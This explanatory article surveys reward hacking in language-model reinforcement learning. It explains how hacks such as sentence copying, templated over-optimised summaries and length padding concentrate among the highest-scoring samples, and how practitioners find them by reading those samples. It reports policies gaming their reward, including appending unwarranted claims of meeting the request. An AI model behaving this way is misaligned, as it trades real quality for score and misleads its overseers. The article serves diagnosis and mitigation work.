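# Reward hacks in language-model training found by reading high-reward samples

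## What is a reward hack, and why do the highest-scoring answers show it?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system that learns from a score finds a way to raise the score without doing better at the task behind it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which also calls this specification gaming, sorts the cases into two overlapping kinds. In one, the scoring rule is flawed, and behaviour that is valid under the rule misses its purpose. In the other, the rule is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a gap that lets the system skip the task. The classic examples come from games and robots. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

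Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then train them further, largely with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The exploits that result are mostly undramatic. Answers grow longer, open with praise for the question, or pass a set of tests by returning the expected values without computing them. Developers first noticed many of these exploits by reading the highest-scoring answers. This works because training reinforces whatever scores well, including exploits.

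### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the policy. At each training step, the policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. The answers differ because the policy picks each word partly at random. Each answer, together with any reasoning and tool calls, is a rollout. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used 32 prompts per step with 16 answers each, or 512 rollouts, for 200 steps. This modest run produced about 100,000 answers, far more than anyone will read.

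Every rollout then gets a score, the reward. What drives the update is the advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus the mean reward of the answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers score 2, 3, 3 and 8. The mean is 4 and the advantages are −2, −1, −1 and +4. The update makes the fourth answer more likely and the other three less likely. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with 64 answers to each question. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards; Baldo and colleagues leave that out.)

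The size of an answer's advantage matters as well as its sign, so GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring answer in a group most strongly. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, GRPO beat a simpler method that reinforces all correct answers equally and doesn't penalize wrong ones. When the score comes only at the end, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, so a flattering first sentence gets as much credit as the calculation after it.

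Left alone, this loop can carry the policy a long way from where it started. Many recipes therefore add a KL penalty, and the training objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model).

The reference model is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of (probability under the policy ÷ probability under the reference model), averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets how heavily training penalises it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes such a penalty at every token, meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the reasoning that the scorer makes small errors on text like the text it learned from, so the policy should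 stay close to such text. Some recent recipes, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty.

### Where the score comes from

One source of reward is a reward model: a language model with its output replaced by a single number. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or another model has read two answers to a prompt and picked the better one. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model,

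P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Training adjusts r until the recorded choices become as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every answer to a given prompt changes no probabilities, so high scores on different prompts are not strictly comparable. That is a good reason to rank answers within each prompt as well as across the whole batch. The formula also doesn't account for why an answer was preferred, so if the preferred answers in the data tended to be longer, length is a good predictor of r.

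A second source is a judge, a language model prompted to score answers, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a common form in *Chasing the Tail*. The judge returns 1 for each criterion the answer meets and 0 for each it doesn't. The reward is the weighted average of these scores, which is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For a prompt that lists a patient's symptoms, the rubric might put a high weight on naming the right diagnosis and a low one on mentioning the typical treatment. Explicit criteria are easier to inspect than a learned number, but they are coarse, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an excellent answer and a great one can easily tie. Baldo and colleagues add that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include.

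For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a third source, a verifier, which is a program that checks the output. It may run unit tests on code or compare a final answer with the known one. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Baldo and colleagues think models can be trained for longer against verifiers than against other scorers. But a verifier that checks only the outcome ignores the reasoning behind it. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), that a flawed scorer may give the same mark to a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

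All three are proxy rewards, which training optimises in place of the quality its designers want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the signal from human preferences "at best a proxy objective".

### Quality, bias and noise

A reward hack is a behaviour that raises the proxy reward without raising the intended quality. One way to make this precise comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who plant known biases in a judge inside a controlled environment called CHERRL. They write the score as a sum:

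score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias is anything other than quality that the scorer systematically rewards, such as a confident tone or a favourite phrase. Noise is the part of the score that varies at random. Under this definition, a training run shows reward hacking when the average bias of the policy's answers rises over training while their average true quality stays flat or falls.

Noise and bias in the reward both push bad answers up the ranking. Noise averages out over thousands of rollouts, but bias persists because it favors a feature of the text that the policy can reproduce.

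Whether training mainly reinforces quality or bias depends on how the answers to a prompt differ. If 16 answers vary a lot in quality and hardly at all in flattery, quality determines most of the advantages. If they are about equally good, either because the policy has mastered the prompt or because it cannot do the task at all, differences in flattery determine which answers score above the mean, even if the judge rewards flattery only slightly. This suggests that hacks should become a bigger problem late in training and on tasks that are too hard, though the argument is only qualitative.

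Other papers use similar definitions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also splits reward into a true and a spurious component, and gives a small example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive on the training data. Skalse and colleagues, who gave the first formal definition, compare whole policies. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher under the proxy and the other scores higher under the true reward.

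Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has three rooms to clean. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore earns a proxy reward of 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values the two rooms twice as much. They prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including randomised ones, no proxy is safe in this sense unless either the proxy or the true reward is constant. They acknowledge that this standard is strict. Two such policies may exist without training ever moving from the better one to the worse, so the theorem doesn't establish how often hacking happens in practice.

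### The early measurement

By 2022, researchers had often seen policies get worse when trained too much against a reward model, but measuring this carefully required many expensive human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that cost by replacing the humans with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised against the proxies. This let them check the gold score at every point in the optimisation.

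They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged: it writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score then followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
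- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α stands for the early gain, β for the later loss, and both depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n up to 60,000, where the prediction held.

The best-of-n result is relevant to reading high-reward samples because best-of-n returns the highest-reward answer out of n. Past a certain n, increasing n lowered the average gold score of the returned answer.

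Larger proxy reward models trained on more comparisons were less prone to overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They attribute most of the decline in quality to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers are better throughout the data, so the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy keeps making answers longer after this stops improving them. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not produce a decline. Choosing higher proxy scores would still raise quality on average, though by less than the scores indicate, so the curve would flatten but never turn down.

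Gao and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their set-up. They use another model's score as the ground truth, so the experiment cannot measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want. An answer that fooled the labellers would count as good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding, reporting that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

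Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Because of the logarithm, collecting more comparisons postpones the problem only slowly, and doubling the KL divergence that the data can support requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

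### Why hacks collect at the top

Curves like these are averages that don't show what the policy has started to do, and usually there is no gold score to plot. To find out what the policy is doing, somebody has to read its answers, and reading the highest-scoring ones works much better than reading a random sample.

An example with invented numbers shows how much more common a trick can be among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose answer quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and one answer in 100, regardless of quality, contains a trick that adds 2 points to its score. The trick raises the mean reward by only 0.02, too little to notice on a training curve, yet about 32% of the top 1% of answers contain it. To reach the top 1%, an answer without the trick needs a quality nearly 2.5 standard deviations above average, which about 7 in 1,000 have. An answer with the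 trick needs less than half a standard deviation above average, which about a third have.

| Answers read | Share with the trick | Expected number among 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 1% | 0.5 |
| Top 10% | 7.5% | 4 |
| Top 1% | 32% | 16 |
| Top 0.1% | 73% | 36 |

Fifty answers drawn at random have about a 40% chance of containing even one instance of the trick, and a single odd phrase is easy to overlook. When sixteen of fifty high-scoring answers share the same oddity, the pattern is easy to see. These answers are still decent. In the same example, an answer in the top 1% that uses the trick has a quality about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.8 for one that doesn't.

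Training selects answers in much the same way. In a group of 16, an answer with the trick scores above the group mean about 97% of the time, and a plain answer about half the time. How far the trick then spreads depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues use the standard result that the optimal policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A trick worth 2 points therefore multiplies its odds by e^(2/β). If it starts in 1% of answers, it ends up in about 7% at β = 1, 36% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.25.

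Quality also rises in this toy model because nothing in it makes the trick reduce quality. The behaviour is a hack, but the run as a whole would not yet meet the CHERRL condition. Real tricks often reduce quality, for example when padding takes up space needed for substance.

None of this means that a high score is evidence of cheating. Kwa and colleagues study the general case, in which the proxy is true quality plus an error, and examine the answers that score above a rising threshold. If the error is independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough, the quality of the remaining answers keeps rising. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that very large errors are more common, then in the limit the remaining answers are no better than the average answer, because nearly all of them passed the threshold through error.

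Kwa and colleagues also examined 16,000 answers from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, scored by an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were close to normally distributed, which suggests the benign case. But the proof for that case assumes that the reward model's errors are unrelated to answer quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice. So the highest-scoring answers are probably a mixture of very good ones and well-disguised mediocre ones, and someone has to read them to tell which are which.

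Scoring errors also do the most damage among the top answers. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if a proxy reverses the order of the best answers but ranks the rest correctly, the policy's win rate (the share of head-to-head comparisons in which its answer beats the reference model's) looks acceptable while the policy stays close to the reference model and collapses as it moves away. A proxy that ranks only the top tenth correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate distances. Their calculation treats the proxy score as a function of true quality alone, so two equally good answers get the same score even if only one contains a trick. The result therefore supports reading the highest-scoring answers, but it doesn't describe what a reader will find in them.

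Baldo and colleagues apply the same logic during a training run. They have a language model search for hacks in rollouts with a positive advantage, since training already discourages the others.

Reading the highest-scoring answers helps find reward hacks only when scores vary by degree, because a pass-or-fail verifier gives legitimate and hacked passes the same score. It also works only for hacks that raise an answer's score above those of other answers to the same prompt. A habit that all the answers share will be as common at the bottom of the ranking as at the top.

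## How do practitioners read high-scoring answers, and what did the first readers find?

Several early cases come from OpenAI, where researchers were training language models on human comparisons by 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes two things that went wrong in work with GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters.

### A flipped sign

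In one task the policy continued a passage from a book. Hired labellers picked the happiest of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. On its own this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. In effect the policy was now maximising

−(sentiment score) − β × KL(policy, reference model),

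so training pushed it towards the worst-rated continuations while keeping it close to fluent English. The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.

Ziegler and colleagues give no reward figures for this run. A training curve is a poor way to detect such a mistake, because training raises whatever reward it is given, whether or not that reward is correct. Reading any single sample would have revealed the problem, but the authors were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller halt a run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

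This was a bug in the reward, and the policy optimized the reward as written. Finding it didn't require reading the highest-scoring samples. The next case was harder to spot.

### Summaries that copied

The same team trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 four-way comparisons. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues found these win rates worrying, because the policy was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), reports the share of summary sentences that do not appear in the source and the team's accuracy check on 30 articles or posts from each dataset.

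| | News articles | Reddit posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New sentences, human-written summaries | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| New sentences, reference model | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| New sentences, policy | 2.5% | 29.0% |
| Accurate summaries, reference model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, policy | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Whether this was a reward hack is less clear than it looks. The reference model copied occasionally, and when it copied it was accurate. The labellers' instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so training reinforced copying as an easy way to tell the truth. The policy was also fairly clever about what it copied. It reproduced the first three words of 78% of news articles, but of only 1.4% of those that began with an uninformative preamble. (The reference model skipped preambles too, so the reward model may not deserve the credit.)

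This doesn't explain why labellers also preferred a trivial baseline, the first three sentences of the source, to the human-written summaries. They did so 89% of the time for news and 97% for Reddit. The researchers read the human-written summaries, judged them accurate, and thought they captured the overall message better than the baseline did. They concluded that labellers who wanted to work quickly checked whether a summary copied from the source and, if it did, chose it.

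The labellers had read a great many of these summaries without objecting to the copying, because it made their job easier. Only readers who weren't paid to get through a queue saw it as a fault. ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with the human-written summary, also suggested a problem. The policy scored slightly below a model trained only to imitate those summaries, although labellers preferred the policy to that model 80% and 97% of the time. But nobody could tell from a slightly lower ROUGE score that the policy was copying.

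### One template for every post

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) continued the Reddit work with larger models. To see how far they could optimise against a reward model before it stopped being useful, they trained policies with a range of KL penalties and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences were negatively correlated with its predictions.

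That curve establishes that the summaries got worse, but it says nothing about how. For that, Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from an over-optimised policy next to the human-written ones. One, about a roommate who secretly charges a guest rent, begins "roommate stubbornly keeps pocketing roommate rent despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The others follow much the same template. Somebody is behaving badly despite something that ought to have prevented it, this harms some part of the writer's life, and the summary closes with a misspelled plea for help. Counting a few features in the eight pairs gives this:

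| Feature | Over-optimised summaries (of 8) | Human-written summaries (of 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "negatively effecting" | 8 | 0 |
| "dumbass" | 8 | 0 |
| Three question marks in a row | 8 | 0 |
| "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise" | 8 | 0 |
| "pls" | 8 | 0 |
| "stubbornly" | 6 | 0 |
| "compromise" | 6 | 0 |
| "postponees" | 4 | 0 |

The content has also drifted. A man who would like to learn gymnastics becomes one who stubbornly puts it off for logistical reasons. Somebody laid off a year ago and deep in debt becomes a kid who cites medical reasons for not looking for work. Some of these details may come from the original posts, which the table omits, so a careful reader would check the posts before calling the details invented.

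*Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online post about language models that keep falling into the same few outputs, remarks that the template works impressively well for compressing almost any request for advice. Each summary fits in a culprit, a grievance, its consequences and what the writer wants. That seems a plausible part of the reason a reward model would score these summaries highly, though it doesn't explain the spelling.

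### Every story ends at a wedding

The same post includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a co-author of both OpenAI papers. Researchers at OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised a policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. Its continuations ended up describing a wedding party whatever opening the researchers gave it. The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the policy ended the first story, inserted a section break, and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

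This account is weaker evidence than the two papers because it is second-hand, the post introduces it as "something like this", and it includes no scores or printed samples. Christiano also said that the researchers had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. The reward model probably measured sentiment crudely and classified weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring ending for any story.

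The habit of ending stories at a wedding becomes visible only when somebody reads several stories with different openings. One story that ends at a wedding is ordinary, and even its individual sentences may be as varied as before. By contrast, when Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty and trained against an automatic sentiment scorer, the policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily", and one sample is enough to see that something is wrong. A KL penalty tends to prevent failures of that kind, and the failures that remain look like normal text.

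### Which answers to draw

These cases suggest a procedure for reading samples, offered here as advice rather than a record of what any one team did. The first step is to choose which rollouts to read.

A score depends on the prompt as well as on the answer. A judge with a rubric may give nearly every answer to a simple request full marks. A reward model's scores aren't strictly comparable between prompts, so some prompts may score high by luck. If a reader takes the obvious approach of sorting all rollouts in a batch by reward and reading from the top, a few easy or lucky prompts can fill the list, and the reader mostly learns what those prompts are like.

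The invented example from the previous section shows how much this matters. There, quality had a standard deviation of 1 point, and one answer in 100 contained a trick worth 2 points. Now suppose that the average score also varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Trick aside, a typical answer in the global top 1% comes from a prompt that scores 2.4 standard deviations above the average prompt, while the answer itself is only about 1.2 points better than the usual answer to that prompt. The best of 16 answers to a prompt is typically nearly 1.8 points better than the usual one. The draws then compare as follows, with 16 answers per prompt:

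| Answers drawn | Share with the trick | Expected number among 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All with positive advantage | 2% | 1 |
| Top 1% by raw score | 7% | 4 |
| Best answer to each prompt | 9% | 5 |
| Top 1% by advantage | 30% | 15 |

Sorting by advantage works best here because it removes the differences between prompts, but prompts whose answers vary widely in score will dominate the list. Including only one or two answers per prompt mostly fixes this.

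Taking the best answer to each prompt gives a weaker concentration of hacks but covers every kind of prompt in the batch, so it is the better sample for finding out whether a habit has spread, say from relationship advice to recipes. Baldo and colleagues have a language model read every rollout with a positive advantage. This discards only about half the rollouts, which leaves too many for a person to read. A later section covers language-model readers.

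Sorting by advantage helps somewhat even when the verifier only returns pass or fail. If one answer out of 16 passes, its advantage is 15/16, but if 15 pass, each of them gets only 1/16. Sorting therefore moves lone passes on tasks that the policy otherwise fails to the top of the list, and these are worth reading whether or not they are real solutions.

### Comparing, collecting and counting

A high-scoring answer is easier to judge next to a low-scoring answer to the same prompt. Because the topic and difficulty are the same, other differences stand out, such as length, opening line or layout. Pairs of about equally good answers are the most informative, since quality can't explain the gap in their scores.

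It also helps to read the reference model's answer to the same prompt. If the reference model already shows the behavior, reinforcement learning didn't create it, though it may have amplified it. In the 2019 work, for example, the reference model copied about 8% of its sentences from the news article, and the policy copied more than 97%.

The comparison also needs the right reference model. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same evasive answer every time to questions such as whether bugs are real, while an older model, davinci, gave varied ones. The post attributed the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A correction now at the top cites several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way, and a footnote adds that davinci was probably not the model it started from. Careful reading had found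 a real repetition, but the post had assumed its cause, and by its own account dozens of people had not challenged the assumption.

Once the comparisons have taught the reader to spot oddities, the next step is to read many high-scoring answers together, on prompts as different from each other as possible. Most people need to see an odd phrase a few times before they notice it, so the number of answers they need to read depends on how common the phrase is in the sample. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least three times, a reader needs 19 answers if 30% contain it, 61 if 10% do, and more than 300 if 2% do. This is another reason to choose the sample carefully. In the example above, sorting by advantage instead of by raw score would cut the reading by roughly three quarters.

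Then the reader writes down the suspected pattern specifically enough for somebody else to count it. "Contains the words *negatively effecting*" is specific enough, and so is "ends at a wedding", although a person or a language model has to count the second. "Sounds insincere" is too vague. The count should compare high-scoring answers, low-scoring answers and the reference model's answers to the same prompts, using rollouts the reader hadn't seen when they first suspected the pattern. Fifty answers contain thousands of phrases, some of which will recur by chance, and counting in the same fifty would only confirm the coincidence.

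If the run saved its earlier rollouts, repeating the count at each stage shows when the habit started. The habit may still be harmless, or a side effect of something else that raises the reward. Finding out requires testing the reward directly, for example by adding the phrase to an answer and scoring it again. A later section covers such tests.

### What practitioners have put on record

The documented practice is less systematic than this. Ziegler and colleagues routinely labelled outputs themselves during their experiments, because they could trust one another to attempt the task honestly. They were uneasy about publishing numbers obtained this way and reported only one such result, an accuracy check on 30 articles from each dataset. Their unease was partly justified. When picking the best of four outputs, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers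 less than half the time, where random choice would give 25%. With judgements this noisy, one reader's opinion of one answer is weak evidence, much weaker than a feature that two readers can both count.

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with labellers in response to the copying episode. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of a continuous stream, gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. When choosing between two summaries, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Collecting the training data this way took thousands of labeller hours and, in their words, "significant researcher time".

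Practitioners can also provoke exploits deliberately. A commenter in the discussion under *on learning to summarize* had used OpenAI's code to train a model on music in ABC notation, a text format for tunes. The commenter recalls letting the policy drift far from the reference model to find adversarial examples, hoping that labelling them would improve the reward model. It didn't seem to work, as the policy just found similar, slightly different ones. This is a single recollection about an unusual domain. Still, even if labelling the results doesn't remove an exploit, over-optimising a spare copy of the policy is an easy way to see it in an exaggerated form, as in the eight Reddit summaries.

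*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training with verifiers on one or a few graphics processors, includes a troubleshooting chart that matches each symptom to a first check. When the reward rises and the evaluation score falls, the first checks are the separate components of the reward and a "behavioral audit" of the policy. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when he extended it to 500. A few dozen answers are enough to notice a habit, but too few to estimate how common it is or which of two models has it worse.

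In Verma's chart, the audit comes after a warning sign. That is reasonable when resources are limited, but it would have helped the first readers little. The copying policy had excellent win rates, and the sign error ran to the end of training while everyone slept. Reading a few samples soon after a run starts, and again at every saved checkpoint, would have caught both with little effort.

The time needed to read high-scoring answers depends mainly on the length of the rollouts. Suppose someone reads 60 short summaries, each with a low-scoring answer and the reference model's answer beside it. At a minute per text, that takes three hours, whereas Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their larger policy with reinforcement learning. But if each rollout is a long coding session with tool calls, and an expert needs half an hour to follow one, reading 60 rollouts takes 30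 hours, not counting any comparison with other answers.

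## Why did high-scoring answers keep getting longer?

Longer answers are often better, so researchers were slow to treat growing length as a reward hack. By 2020 they had noticed that reinforcement learning lengthened a model's outputs. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that most earlier work dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. The paper measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length alone and found that, for some datasets, nearly all of it did.

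### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Suppose labellers compare pairs of answers that differ in length by 100 tokens, and they prefer the longer answer 60% of the time. Many of those choices are sound, because the longer answer includes a step that the shorter one skips. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference means the longer answer's reward is about 0.4 points higher. A reward model that doesn't detect what made the longer answers better can still fit the data by adding 0.4 points for every 100 tokens.

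Training then turns this mild preference into a large shift. As described earlier, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β). If answer lengths are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the reward rises by w per token, the mean length increases by

w × s² / β.

With w = 0.004, s = 50 tokens and β = 0.1, the increase is 100 tokens, or two standard deviations. This raises the share of answers longer than the old average from half to 98%. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that reward keeps rising with length without limit. But they illustrate how training on the judgments of labellers who prefer longer answers only three times in five can produce a policy that almost always writes answers longer than the old average.

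Reward models rely on length more than the labels justify. In one of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, always choosing the longer answer matched the labellers only 56% of the time. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers tracked the model's confidence in each comparison during training and found that it learned little from most of them. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when they were wrong. A reward model can easily learn to favour length, but quality is hard to learn from noisy choices, even tens of thousands of them.

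Whether a reward model favors longer or shorter answers depends on the comparisons it was trained on. Singhal and colleagues trained one on harmlessness, which a short refusal usually satisfies, instead of helpfulness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and training a language model to score well on it did not lengthen the answers.

### The 2023 measurements

The main experiments trained Llama-7B models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and used three sets of comparisons between answers. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from technical question-and-answer sites, with the more upvoted answer labelled as better. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote one answer under instructions to be helpful and the other under instructions to be unhelpful.

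To separate length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the policy with the reference model inside each bucket. Any gain that remained could not come from length. They also ran training with the learned reward removed and this one in its place:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens. This reward contains no information about what the answer says. A set of prompted language models then judged each policy's answers against the reference model's.

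| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Mean tokens, reference model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens, policy with learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 reference answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

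Stack's share is lower partly because its answers started near the length limit and had little room to grow. The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks because few of the policy's answers were as short as the reference model's. With a stronger KL penalty, the two models' answer lengths overlapped more, and length still accounted for 85% of the gain.

The length-only result isn't evidence that the judges just counted tokens. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won almost as often as the ordinary policy with answers about half as long, averaging 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the reference model gave longer text (141 tokens) but didn't win at all. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the reference model, so a policy that must write more while staying close to that model has to add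 description. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

So the length-only policies may really have improved a little. The experiment still undermines the win rate as evidence that a reward model has learned what people value, since a reward that ignored content did equally well. However, the models were small, and the judges may also have had a length bias.

### What the extra words were

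Singhal and colleagues print answers from before and after training, including a pair on why adults don't roll out of bed. The reference model's 29-word answer is that they have developed the muscle memory to keep still. The trained policy's answer is about 175 words long. It gives the same reason, then adds that moving in one's sleep is uncomfortable, that falling out of bed could hurt, and that some people choose to stay in one position. It also mentions medical conditions and medication. It ends by calling the matter mostly one of "choice and comfort", which contradicts its first sentence. Both answers begin by restating the question, so training didn't create that habit.

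Another question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The reference model gives a short answer and wrongly picks paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly picks iron nails and aluminium nails, then explains why a magnet wouldn't work for each of the other options. Most of that explanation is unnecessary, but a reader who marked down every long answer would prefer the wrong answer here.

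*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found padding in creative writing. A policy trained against an ordinary reward model appended explanations of how well its text met the user's request, whether or not it did. These explanations made up 22% of its average answer, compared with under 5% for a policy trained with a different algorithm against a model that compares two answers and writes a critique. The first policy's answers also degenerated into gibberish early in training. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, that policy still got the highest score in the comparison, 8.87, while the second got 8.29. On the team's own test, which they report tracks human judgement, the first policy scored 2.83 and the second 3.84.

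The ordinary reward model had been the more accurate of the two on held-out creative writing comparisons, 65% to 58%. A reward model's accuracy on existing answers is a poor predictor of what a policy will do to raise its score.

### Length bias in newer rewards

Since 2023, some reward models have come to favor shorter answers on some tasks. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models prefer the correct solution to a school mathematics problem. An older model based on DeBERTa chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The newer Skywork-Qwen-8B chose correctly 71% and 85% of the time, respectively, so short wrong answers fooled it more often than long ones.

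The bias toward longer answers persists on open-ended tasks. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a large reasoning model, describes a generative reward model, a language model trained to write an assessment and then give a score. It scored longer outputs above better concise ones. Before training, the team tried to fix this with examples of many lengths, adversarial examples and changes to the reward model's architecture, but these measures often failed once reinforcement learning began. The team then monitored length during the run and recalibrated the reward model whenever outputs grew without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. They also clipped and normalised the reward to limit the effect of extreme scores. The report doesn't give the number of times monitoring detected this problem or how much recalibration shortened the outputs.

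*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that under ordinary GRPO against a reward model, Qwen3-8B's average answer on a chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

Rubrics were meant to make the reward more explicit, but they also favour length. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) points out that a longer research plan is more likely to address more of the criteria, even if the judge is unbiased. The measurements in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fit this. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and length was strongly correlated with meeting criteria that require something to be present but almost unrelated to meeting those that require something to be absent. The paper claims only a correlation. It also notes that longer answers make more claims that could be wrong. If every claim has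 a 97% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is entirely correct 74% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 40% of the time.

### Growth that the reward does not explain

Models that reason before answering also write longer responses as training proceeds, even when a verifier checks only the final answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of this growth comes from a division in the GRPO loss. Many researchers had taken the growth as a sign that the models were learning to reflect.

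GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. Each token's share of the update is therefore

advantage / number of tokens in the answer.

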